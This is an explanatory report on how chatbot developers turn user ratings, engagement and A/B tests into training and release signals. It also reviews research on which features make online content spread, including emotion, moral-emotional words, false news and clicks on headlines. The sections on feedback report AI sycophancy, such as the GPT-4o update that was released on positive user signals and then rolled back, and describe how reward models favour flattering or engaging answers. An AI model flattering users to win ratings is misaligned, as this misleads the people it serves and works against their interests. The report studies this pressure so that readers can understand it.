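# What live user feedback selects for in deployed language models

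## How ratings and usage data become training signals

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers written messages with text from a large language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing and then train it again to behave as an assistant, a stage they call post-training. They go on doing this after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine at the company that runs ChatGPT: five major updates in the first year of its GPT-4o model, each with new post-training. (Sycophancy is flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests.)

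Once a model is public, its developer also learns how people react to it. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add an emoji, ask for a different answer, keep talking, or leave and come back the next day. User feedback is any such signal, whether people give it on purpose or the company infers it from their behaviour. When a company trains on this feedback or uses it to choose between models, it selects for some features of answers, making them more common and others rarer.

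Social media companies have long ranked posts by clicks and shares, and researchers have spent years measuring whether this favors emotional arousal, moral language and novelty over accuracy. Chatbot ratings raise the same question about which features they favor, but for a newer product that talks to the person rating it.

### The signals and who gives them

Few users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for software developers, rated about 200 turns, which made up 0.6% of all turns and appeared in 2% of conversations. Emoji reactions can be even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found heart reactions, which Meta calls Love Reactions, on roughly 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. To leave one, a user has to press and hold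 a message and then pick the heart. These reactions were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. The data probably leaves out people who got a practical answer, such as a working spreadsheet formula, and left.

A thumbs-up or a heart also doesn't show why the user gave it. The answer may have been correct, or kind, or just the last one in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, notes that users tended to give the thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained on these ratings therefore scored wordy answers above questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights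 are common.

User behaviour fills some of the gaps, because engagement signals, which measure use, exist for nearly every response without anyone having to volunteer them. Nie and colleagues recorded whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. This signal is ambiguous, since people continue both when they like an answer and when it was wrong and they have to ask again. Stopping is ambiguous too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages, and suggests this is because satisfied users often just end the conversation. A ten-minute continuation signal counts these departures as failures. Regenerated answers are also hard to interpret, because a person who asks for a second version may have disliked the first or may want a choice.

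Return visits are closer to what a company cares about, but they are measured per user, not per answer. Han and colleagues defined retention as being active between days 8 and 14 after first use, and compared it with users' first-day reactions. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart, which is a hundred times the overall rate of hearts, went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The regression controlled for first-day usage, but these are still correlations. People who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back.

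A user's next message, such as "That's not what I asked", gives more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies typically discard such messages as training material and proposes learning from them directly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports frequent negative feedback in the later turns of real chat logs and very little praise.

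### From a log to a reward model

Developers cannot train directly on heart reactions, because almost no response has one and because the new model will write responses that nobody has rated yet. They therefore train a reward model to predict the reaction. It takes a conversation and a response and returns a score for how favourably people will receive the response.

The raw material is a log. For each response, Han and colleagues stored up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the response itself and a label: 1 if the user left a heart, 0 if not. They took Llama3-8B, a small Meta language model, and replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number. Write $x$ for the conversation, $y$ for the response, $s$ for the label and $u_\theta(x,y)$ for that number. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the number into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss,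 binary cross-entropy, is then

$$L = -\left[\, s \log \sigma(u_\theta(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u_\theta(x,y))\big) \right]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. If the user left a heart, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a heart, which is about 0.1 if it predicted 90% and about 2.3 if it predicted 10%. If the user left no heart, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to no heart. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small.

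Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of similar responses that drew a reaction. The score therefore estimates how often people react, with no separate estimate of whether the answer was good, and a response that gets no reaction counts as a negative example. Han and colleagues found early on that the reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

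Hearts are so rare that a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. To correct for this, Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples. If every heart came from a separate message, collecting those 100,000 hearts at the natural rate would take about 100 million messages, which only a very large service can supply. Raising the share inflates the predicted probabilities but should leave the ranking of responses mostly intact.

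### How paid annotators differ

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on paid annotators. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one under written guidelines. The usual loss for the reward model is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r_\theta$ the score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so anything that the conversation adds to both of them cancels. Yes/no labels from users have no such protection. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed a great deal between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer. It could also lean on the user's mood in earlier turns.

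Annotation is expensive. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, treats a contract of about $500,000, delivered weekly over roughly six weeks, as a small one. Annotation is also noisy, since annotators choose the better of two answers and both may be wrong. The best reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on annotators' choices matched those choices about 75% of the time on logged conversations and 65% on live ones.

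Han and colleagues argue on principle for learning from users, because annotators follow priorities that researchers wrote down and the people who use the product have other goals. Nie and colleagues, at the same company, still made annotators' preferences their main reward, because they could control the quality of that data and found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Both arguments can be right, since annotators may miss what users want and users' clicks are a poor measure of it.

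### Changing the model

The model in training is the policy: a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning has the policy write responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those with high scores. Without a limit, the policy would drift to whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting point:

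$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. In the exact solution, each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and then rescaled so that the total is one. If one answer scores one point above another, this multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.25$. A slight preference in what people click can therefore become a strong preference in the model if $\beta$ is small. Real training runs stop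 short of the exact solution, but they move the probabilities in the same direction.

The reference model can change during training. Nie and colleagues used a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so the reference moved with the policy. Several rounds of training could therefore move the policy further from the initial model than one round's penalty suggests.

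Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply the same pressure. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy on the highest-scoring one. Han and colleagues used N = 4 and added a KL penalty. A feature can spread quickly this way. Suppose it appears in 10% of responses, and the reward model always scores a response with the feature above one without it. The chance that at least one of four responses has it is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, so 34% of the winning responses have it. If the policy copies the winners perfectly, a second round raises the share to 81%. Actual reward models are less consistent and policies copy less well, so these figures are upper limits.

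User feedback is rarely the only reward. Han and colleagues weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, both from annotators, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation to help rank candidate responses and trained on the top candidates, but kept user signals out of the reinforcement learning itself. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is at the other extreme. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

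### Selection at release

User feedback acts a second time when a company decides whether to release a finished candidate model. In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the current model or the candidate and compares the results. Before an update, OpenAI runs one with a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Nie and colleagues at Meta typically gave each arm of the test 10% of traffic and measured breadth and depth of engagement after a week. Breadth was the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all. Depth was the amount of engagement among users who had any, so a model could raise it by driving away its lightest users.

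This second selection can happen even when the training data contains no user ratings. Suppose a company trains two candidate models entirely on paid annotation and automatic checks, and one comes out slightly more flattering by accident of the data mix. If users in the trial give that model more thumbs-ups or spend longer with it, the company ships it and starts the next round of training from it. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of responses. Training methods can be selected the same way. Nie and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in an A/B test and switched to the one that brought more engagement.

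A reward model scores one response at a time, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict that way. An A/B test can measure return visits directly, but it compares whole models, so it cannot show which of their many small differences users liked.

A reward model can also be used instead of the trial. Han and colleagues propose checking predicted hearts before each release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety, and holding back any model predicted to receive fewer hearts. Hearts would then affect which models users get, even if the company never trained a policy on them.

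OpenAI says it also considers benchmark tests, safety evaluations and hands-on sessions with expert testers when deciding whether to release a model. But user signals can outweigh these. OpenAI says it launched the April 2025 GPT-4o update because user signals were positive, even though some testers were uneasy about it. It soon rolled the update back.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI is the most explicit of the large developers about how it uses feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it describes teaching its models with "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", and in a longer account a few days later it confirms that thumbs data served as an additional reward in the April update. OpenAI has therefore acknowledged that user feedback acts as a selection pressure both in training and at release. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the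 company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reserves a similar right. Under the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, it may store a rated conversation for up to five years and use the feedback to conduct research, study user behaviour and train models. Under the business version, Anthropic does not train on customers' data by default, but it may train on conversations they rate. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists thumbs feedback among the material used to improve models. It is unclear from these documents whether a rating serves as a reward, as a filter for bad examples or as a statistic.

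Google's terms are broader. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the guidance published with it, saved activity includes feedback and product usage, and Google uses it to train generative models, among other purposes. If a user has turned off activity saving and then sends feedback, Google also receives their chats from the last 24 hours. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* has a similar exception for Gemini Notebook, a research tool, that doesn't apply to workplace and school accounts.

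Because of these exceptions, conversations that someone chose to rate make up most of what can be used for training from people who have opted out and from business customers whose data is excluded by default.

Meta has published the most technical detail, in the reports by Han and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) found that Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy extends to prompts, responses and feedback given to Meta's AI.

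Outsiders know little about xAI, the developer of Grok. Its privacy policy allows it to use thumbs ratings to "develop and improve" the service. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes that passage and gives the company zero for disclosing which usage data it trains on. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* also gives OpenAI zero on a related item, data acquisition methods. The main evidence there is a line in a system card (the technical document issued with a model) about information that users or human trainers "provide or generate".

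Both reports belong to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 developers. Seven of them submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. The index has indicators for the main sources of usage data in training and for how companies notify users. It has none for how much weight user ratings carry in the reward or which metrics decide a release, so a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing either.

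## What share counts show about emotion, moral language, novelty and truth

News sites and social networks have long shown how often people share things, and researchers have used these counts to study which features of a text make it spread. The studies are large and mostly observational. Researchers usually compare texts that already differ in a feature, rather than assigning the feature at random, and adjust for the other differences they can measure.

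Widely shared content is also often not widely liked, which Rathje and Van Bavel call the paradox of virality in *Psychology of virality*. A text could therefore be shared often and still do badly on a thumbs-up button.

### Emotion and arousal

The best-known study of emotion and sharing, Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, tracked the New York Times home page from 30 August to 30 November 2008. Every 15 minutes, a program recorded the articles on the page and the paper's list of the articles readers had e-mailed most in the past 24 hours. Of the 6,956 articles, 20% made the list.

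Berger and Milkman expected arousal, meaning how activating an emotion is, to matter more than whether the emotion is pleasant, because sharing takes some effort and activated people are readier to act. Anger, anxiety and awe are high in arousal and should increase sharing, while sadness is low and should reduce it. Human raters read a random sample of 2,566 of the articles and scored from 1 to 5 how strongly each one evoked a given emotion. An article on Wall Street bonuses scored high on anger, and one on a rare treatment that reportedly cured an AIDS patient scored high on awe. Software measured positivity by subtracting the percentage of negative words from the percentage of positive ones.

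The results fit the prediction. An article one standard deviation angrier than average had a 34% higher predicted probability of making the list. Awe raised the probability by 30% and anxiety by 21%, while sadness lowered it by 16%. These changes are relative, so the extra anger raises an article's probability from the overall rate of 20% to about 27%. (The 34% is a change in probability, although the paper's text calls it a change in odds. The regression coefficient of 0.38 implies a 46% rise in odds.) Positivity raised the probability by 13%. Negative words also helped, though less than positive ones, so both kinds of emotional article did better than unemotional ones.

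Practical value also raised the probability by 30%, as much as awe did, while interest raised it by 25% and surprise by 14%. The emotional measures left most of the outcome unexplained. A model with positivity, overall emotionality and the four specific emotions had a McFadden's R², a common measure of fit for such regressions, of 0.07. This rose to 0.28 when Berger and Milkman added practical value, interest, surprise, length, the author's fame and the article's place on the page.

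The list counts total e-mails, not e-mails per reader, so an angry headline might raise an article's count by bringing in more readers without making any of them more likely to forward it. The regression adjusts for the hours an article spent in each part of the home page, but that is only a rough stand-in for readership. The period was also unusual because banks were failing and the United States was electing a president, so anger and anxiety were tied to major news. When Berger and Milkman compared articles within the same section of the paper, the coefficient for anger fell from 0.38 to 0.29, and the one for sadness was no longer significant at the 5% level. Since all the articles came from one professional newsroom, the study provides little evidence about accuracy.

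Three small experiments, with 45 to 49 participants each, tested whether emotion affects sharing. In one, people read about an airline that broke a band's guitars. In the angrier version, the baggage handlers did not seem to care and the airline refused to pay; in the milder one, it offered to help. Average willingness to share was 5.7 out of 7 for the angrier version and 3.4 for the milder one. In another experiment, with a story about an injured woman, sadness reduced willingness to share, which averaged 2.4 for the sadder version and 3.8 for the less sad one. In both cases, the version people were more willing to share also produced higher reported arousal. But each experiment used a single story, the versions differed in their facts as well as their mood, and participants only reported what they would share.

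The audience seems to matter too. A survey of 343 readers found that they mostly sent articles to friends and relatives. Halfway through the study, Berger and Milkman also began tracking which articles appeared in the most blogs. Emotional, positive and anger-inducing articles did well there too, and sad ones did badly, but useful articles were, if anything, slightly less likely to be among the most blogged.

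Berger's (2025) review of the field since then, *What Gets Shared, and Why?*, attributes much of this to impression management, meaning that people share things that make them look good. Surprising or novel items make the sharer seem well informed, and useful ones make the sharer seem helpful. The same motive leads people to embellish. Berger cites research in which more than half of the stories people told were distorted in some way, and people were more likely to pass on a story about a 200-pound fish than one about a 10-pound fish. Impression management can also explain why both praise and criticism spread. People praise things they chose themselves, because a good choice reflects well on them, and criticize other people's experiences to look better by comparison. People who rate a chatbot's answer in private, unlike people who share, have no audience to impress.

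### The dispute over moral-emotional words

Berger suggests that impression management may also be behind the spread of moral outrage. The main evidence that moral outrage spreads comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, for which Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words from two existing dictionaries, one of moral terms and one of emotional terms. "Duty" appears only in the moral dictionary and "fear" only in the emotional one. The 159 words that appear in both, such as "hate", are the moral-emotional words.

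Their model of the expected number of retweets was

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{retweets}] = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 E + b_3 W + \text{controls}$$

where $M$ counts the purely moral words in a tweet, $E$ the purely emotional ones and $W$ the moral-emotional ones. The controls were the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link, picture or video. Each additional moral-emotional word multiplies the expected number of retweets by $e^{b_3}$, the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means no relationship.

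Tweets got about 20% more retweets for each word that was both moral and emotional (the ratio was 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change). If the model holds, two such words give 44% more. Purely moral words made almost no difference (0.98, 0.99 and 1.04), and purely emotional words helped on two of the three topics (1.00, 1.15 and 1.08), so the combination seemed to matter more than either part. But at least 70% of the messages on every topic got no retweets, so for most tweets a 20% increase is very small in absolute terms.

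Which moral emotions spread depended on the topic. On climate change, each negative moral-emotional word went with 31% more retweets, while positive ones made no clear difference. On same-sex marriage, where the mood on Twitter was celebratory, each positive word went with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Anger went with more retweets on climate change but fewer on same-sex marriage. Only sadness had a consistent relationship with retweets across topics, with 27% fewer on average, in line with the newspaper study. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also went with a larger increase in retweets among people on the poster's own political side than among opponents.

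Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reran the original analysis on the published data and got the same numbers. They then applied the method to six other sets of tweets. To check the method, they also tested an implausible predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occur in a tweet.

| Tweets about | Number of tweets | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word | Change in sharing per letter X, Y or Z |
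|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| The Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | +2% (not significant) | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | −11% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | +1% (not significant) | −11% |

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six datasets, and the COVID-19 result disappeared (to +1%) once Burton and colleagues added the original controls. The three letters predicted more sharing in four datasets. Taken on its own, the letter count fitted the data better than the moral-emotional word count in five of the six. The full model, with all three kinds of words, fitted worse than the letter count in only two.

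Some of these failures are stronger evidence than others. The election set contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show how tweets that spread differ from those that don't. The Women's March set is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 23% decrease to a 38% increase, which includes the original 20% increase. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss, because the set is large and the decrease is clear. A poor dictionary doesn't obviously explain that result either. In a separate collection of hand-labelled tweets, Burton and colleagues found that the dictionaries identified moral expression fairly well in #MeToo tweets, though they did little better than chance in hate speech.

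The letters probably stand in for something else, most obviously length, since a longer tweet contains more of every letter. The comparison is damaging because a count of moral-emotional words could also pick up a hidden difference between tweets, and longer tweets have room for more of those words too. Burton and colleagues then ran the regression under every combination of controls and outlier rules they considered defensible, with length among the controls. The typical coefficient for moral-emotional words was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller report and slightly negative for #MeToo, while the typical coefficient for the letters was positive for all three topics.

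The original researchers' answer to the criticism is *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), though an early version was public in April 2021, months before the criticism appeared in a journal. It reports a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, which found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. The replication covered five newer disputes, including the Kavanaugh hearings, the death of George Floyd and mask-wearing, according to *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021). The paper also reports a meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories, with about 4.8 million messages, which found an average increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a register of replications,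 gives 13% (interval 6% to 20%).

Across many topics and several research groups, the average relationship is positive, although smaller than the first study suggested. This answers the charge that the finding does not generalise. The researchers also committed to a method before seeing the results, which partly answers the complaint about flexible analysis. Burton and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since one registered analysis is still only one of many defensible ones. Brady, Rathje and colleagues also got a positive result when they used GPT-3.5, a language model, instead of a word list to identify moral-emotional content, so the effect doesn't depend on the word list.

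The point behind the three letters is harder to answer with more data of the same kind. If longer tweets, or tweets by more skilful authors, contain more moral-emotional words and also spread further, then 27 studies that share this problem will give similar results, and their average will be precise without isolating the effect of the words. The interval from 6% to 19% also describes only the mean across studies, and a single topic can fall well outside it, as #MeToo did.

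Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, reanalysed all nine disputed datasets, using a language model to identify moral content. They report a significant positive relationship between moral content and sharing in seven, with ratios as high as 3.7, and the #MeToo result changes from a decrease to a 92% increase. This is early work, and the new and older figures don't measure the same thing. The study estimates the effect of moral content in general, with moral-emotional words as a control. Most of the older figures it cites from Burton and colleagues seem to be for moral-emotional words, while those from the 2017 study are for purely moral ones. The language model was also only slightly better than the dictionaries at matching human judgements of whether a tweet had any moral content (72% accuracy against 68% to 70%). The results make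 it more plausible that word lists miss much moral language, but they don't show that the true effect is three times as large as previously thought.

Some newer work examines when moral-emotional language spreads. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that, in Chinese social media data, such language spread widely when a controversy centred on individuals. The relationship between moral-emotional language and sharing weakened when the controversy concerned governance, or even reversed after adjustment for very active users. This pattern fits the uneven results on Twitter better than the idea that each moral-emotional word increases sharing by a fixed amount does.

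### False news and novelty

None of these studies recorded whether a message was true. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral did so in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), for about 126,000 rumour cascades that about three million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets that starts from one tweet, so if ten people post the same claim independently, they start ten cascades.

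The researchers found the cascades by searching for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites and tracing each reply back to the tweet it answered. They labeled each claim true, false or mixed based on the fact-checkers' verdicts, which agreed with one another at least 95% of the time. The true claims in the main dataset are therefore ones that somebody had doubted enough to check, and they may spread differently from reporting that nobody questions.

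False claims spread more than true ones on every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Their retweet chains never exceeded ten retweets from the original tweet, while those of false claims reached 19. The gap was widest for politics. Automated accounts sped up true and false news equally, so they did not explain the gap. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently, so their reach did not explain it either. With the original author's followers, activity and account age held constant, a false claim was still 70% more likely to be retweeted.

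Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was the reason. To measure it, they took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and sampled some 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before the retweet. They also trained a topic model on ten million tweets. The model learns which words tend to occur together and describes any tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. A rumour counts as novel if its mixture is far from that of those earlier tweets. One of the three distances they used was the KL divergence, which developers also use to keep a chatbot close to its starting point.

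False rumours were more novel on all three distances. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.42 and 0.46, a substantial difference. Replies to false rumours also contained more words of surprise (0.21) and disgust (0.10). Replies to true ones contained more words of sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, but these gaps were all about 0.06 or less. Differences this small easily reach statistical significance in a dataset of this size, so the common claim that truth inspires joy and trust has little support.

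The novelty measure captures how new a topic is to the user, not how new the claim is. A dull fact about an obscure subject would therefore score as more novel than a startling lie about a politician the user reads about every day. Vosoughi and colleagues write that they cannot claim novelty causes retweets. Emotion is a rival explanation because it tends to accompany novelty. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found that the false rumours themselves contained more negative language than the true ones, and more words of disgust, fear and surprise. False cascades also lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 for true ones.

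Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they are large, so depth and breadth are not evidence separate from size. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander reanalyzed the same data, comparing false cascades with true cascades of equal size, and nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. When they did the same with cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, differences in shape remained, so the method can detect them.

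The finding that false cascades are larger still holds. A somewhat higher chance that each person who sees a false claim passes it on can explain this. In a simple model where each tweet in a cascade leads on average to $R$ further retweets, with $R$ below 1, the average cascade has $1 + R + R^2 + \dots = 1/(1-R)$ tweets. That is 5 tweets at $R = 0.8$ and 10 at $R = 0.9$, so a rise of one eighth in people's readiness to share doubles the average size. The large gaps that Vosoughi and colleagues reported are therefore compatible with a modest preference for false claims, or for something that false claims tend to have.

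Outrage may be one reason misinformation spreads. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues studied more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 people. Links from unreliable sources drew more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. More outrage was associated with more sharing for both kinds of source, and the association was at least as strong for misinformation as for trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first when it provoked outrage.

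On this account, people share what outrages them and need not prefer falsehood. Unreliable publishers supply more outrage, perhaps because the facts do not limit what they can write. This would connect the work on moral emotion with the work on false news. The account is weaker because McLoughlin and colleagues judged accuracy by source, not by article. Unreliable sites also publish true stories, and reputable ones make mistakes, so the data show that low-quality outlets provoke outrage but do not directly show that false claims do.

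### Cause, author and ranking

A stable correlation between a feature and sharing doesn't show that the feature causes the sharing. Outrageous words may go with outrageous events, and people may be sharing because of the event. Burton and colleagues note that in epidemiology, standard regressions on social networks have made acne, headaches and even height look contagious. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the wording and keeping the event the same. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports experiments in which moral-emotional language made people more inclined to share a message. People who shared such messages looked more committed to their own side, while the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. This fits Berger's account of sharing as a way to manage one's image, but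 the experiments measured intentions to share, in a partisan setting.

Differences between authors also make share counts hard to interpret. Most users in the 2017 Twitter study appeared in the data only once, so the researchers could not compare those users' heated posts with their calm ones. Adjusting for followers helps, but it doesn't account for how devoted those followers are or how well the author writes. The effect of the same words also varies with the speaker. PsyPost's *Moral-emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016* describes a study in which conservatives, including Donald Trump, gained more retweets from moral-emotional language than liberals did. In the Chinese data, ordinary users gained most from emotional wording, while verified and institutional accounts gained little.

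A few famous authors can also determine the result. The typical tweet gets no retweets and a rare one gets 100,000, and researchers have no agreed rule for which extreme values to exclude. When Burton and colleagues reran the analyses, changing the controls and removing the top 10, 100 or 1,000 tweets could turn a positive relationship negative or insignificant within the same dataset.

The platform also affects every share count. The number of shares is the number of people who saw a message multiplied by the fraction who shared it, and only the fraction reflects people's preferences. On a social network, ranking software helps determine how many people see a post, and it may favour posts that are already getting reactions. If it does, a small early lead for an angry post brings more viewers and therefore more shares, even if each viewer is only slightly more inclined to share it. This is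 less of a problem in the New York Times data, because Berger and Milkman knew where each article had appeared on the page and for how long, and editors had made those decisions before the article could reach the most e-mailed list. In 2017, Brady and colleagues adjusted for the number of followers but not for how many people were shown each tweet. Separating readers' preferences from the effects of ranking requires an experiment that shows people different versions of a message at random, or a comparison between a ranked feed and an unranked one.

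## Randomised headline tests and audits of social media feeds

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, was an early producer of clickbait, or headlines designed to draw clicks. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks, much like best-of-N sampling with readers in place of a reward model. Upworthy later opened its records to researchers, who could compare different headlines for the same story. This avoided the differences in events, authors and ranking that complicate share counts.

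### Negative words and group identity

For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. They fixed their hypotheses using a separate pilot sample before they received the main data. They then removed tests with only one headline, most of which had compared pictures, leaving 12,448 tests with about four headlines each. On average, readers clicked a headline 1.39% of the times it appeared.

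The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard word list and compared headlines within each test. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word was associated with 2.3% more clicks and each additional positive word with 1.0% fewer. For a headline shown 100,000 times, one more negative word raises the expected number of clicks from 1,390 to about 1,422. Two other word lists gave similar results. The pattern held even though Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news.

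Because Upworthy assigned visitors at random, a consistent difference in clicks between two headlines must come from the headlines. But editors chose the words and changed other things at the same time, so the negative words may not be the cause. In one test, a headline about a rape at work and a boss who tries to silence the victim drew clicks from 0.92% of viewers. The alternative, a request for 12 minutes to support the troops, drew 0.21%. The first headline is more negative, but it also reveals far more about the story. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, but those adjustments don't capture a difference like this. The 2.3% is therefore best read as the typical advantage of headlines that contain a negative word. Inserting such a word into a finished headline might have a larger or smaller effect.

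Clicks varied much more with a story's date than with its wording. The regression coefficient for date implies that the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation later a story was published, compared with a rise of 1.5% for each standard deviation increase in negative wording. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new to readers. This is novelty of style, whereas the research on false rumours measured novelty of topic. Upworthy's audience and Facebook's rules were also changing in those years, so the decline may have other causes.

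Negative wording raises clicks more when it concerns a group the reader doesn't belong to. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines with 164 million views. Headlines with negative language alone drew 4.3% more clicks, those with language about group identity alone drew 5.9% more, and those with both drew 9.9% more. On average, then, the combined effect was close to the sum of the two separate effects. But negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, and negativity about in-groups by only 1.6%.

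In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) used the same collection of tests to check a wide range of advice from earlier research and the industry. The recommended features of language affected clicks, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the advice. All three analyses depend on one site with an unusual style, so their agreement on some points is weak evidence about other publishers.

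### Headline tests on other sites

A much broader study, *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, combined more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and found that negative wording had no effect on average. The results differed greatly between platforms, and neither the content nor the structure of the sites explained the differences.

The proposed explanation is that readers want different things from news. In five experiments with 8,369 people, the researchers varied how harsh or emotional a headline was. Some participants imagined wanting either trustworthy facts or something fun to read, while others reported which they usually want. All rated how likely they were to read each article. Among people who wanted credible news, negative language made a headline seem manipulative and reduced their interest, even when the topic was important to society.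 The same language could make a headline more appealing to people who wanted enjoyment.

This explanation would reconcile the two sets of tests if Upworthy's visitors mostly came to be entertained, which seems likely for a site built on viral stories. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for an average effect of zero, because the field tests recorded what people clicked, while the experiments on goals recorded what people said they would read in an imagined situation. The zero average also does not refute the Upworthy result, since the effect could be slightly positive on some sites and negative on others.

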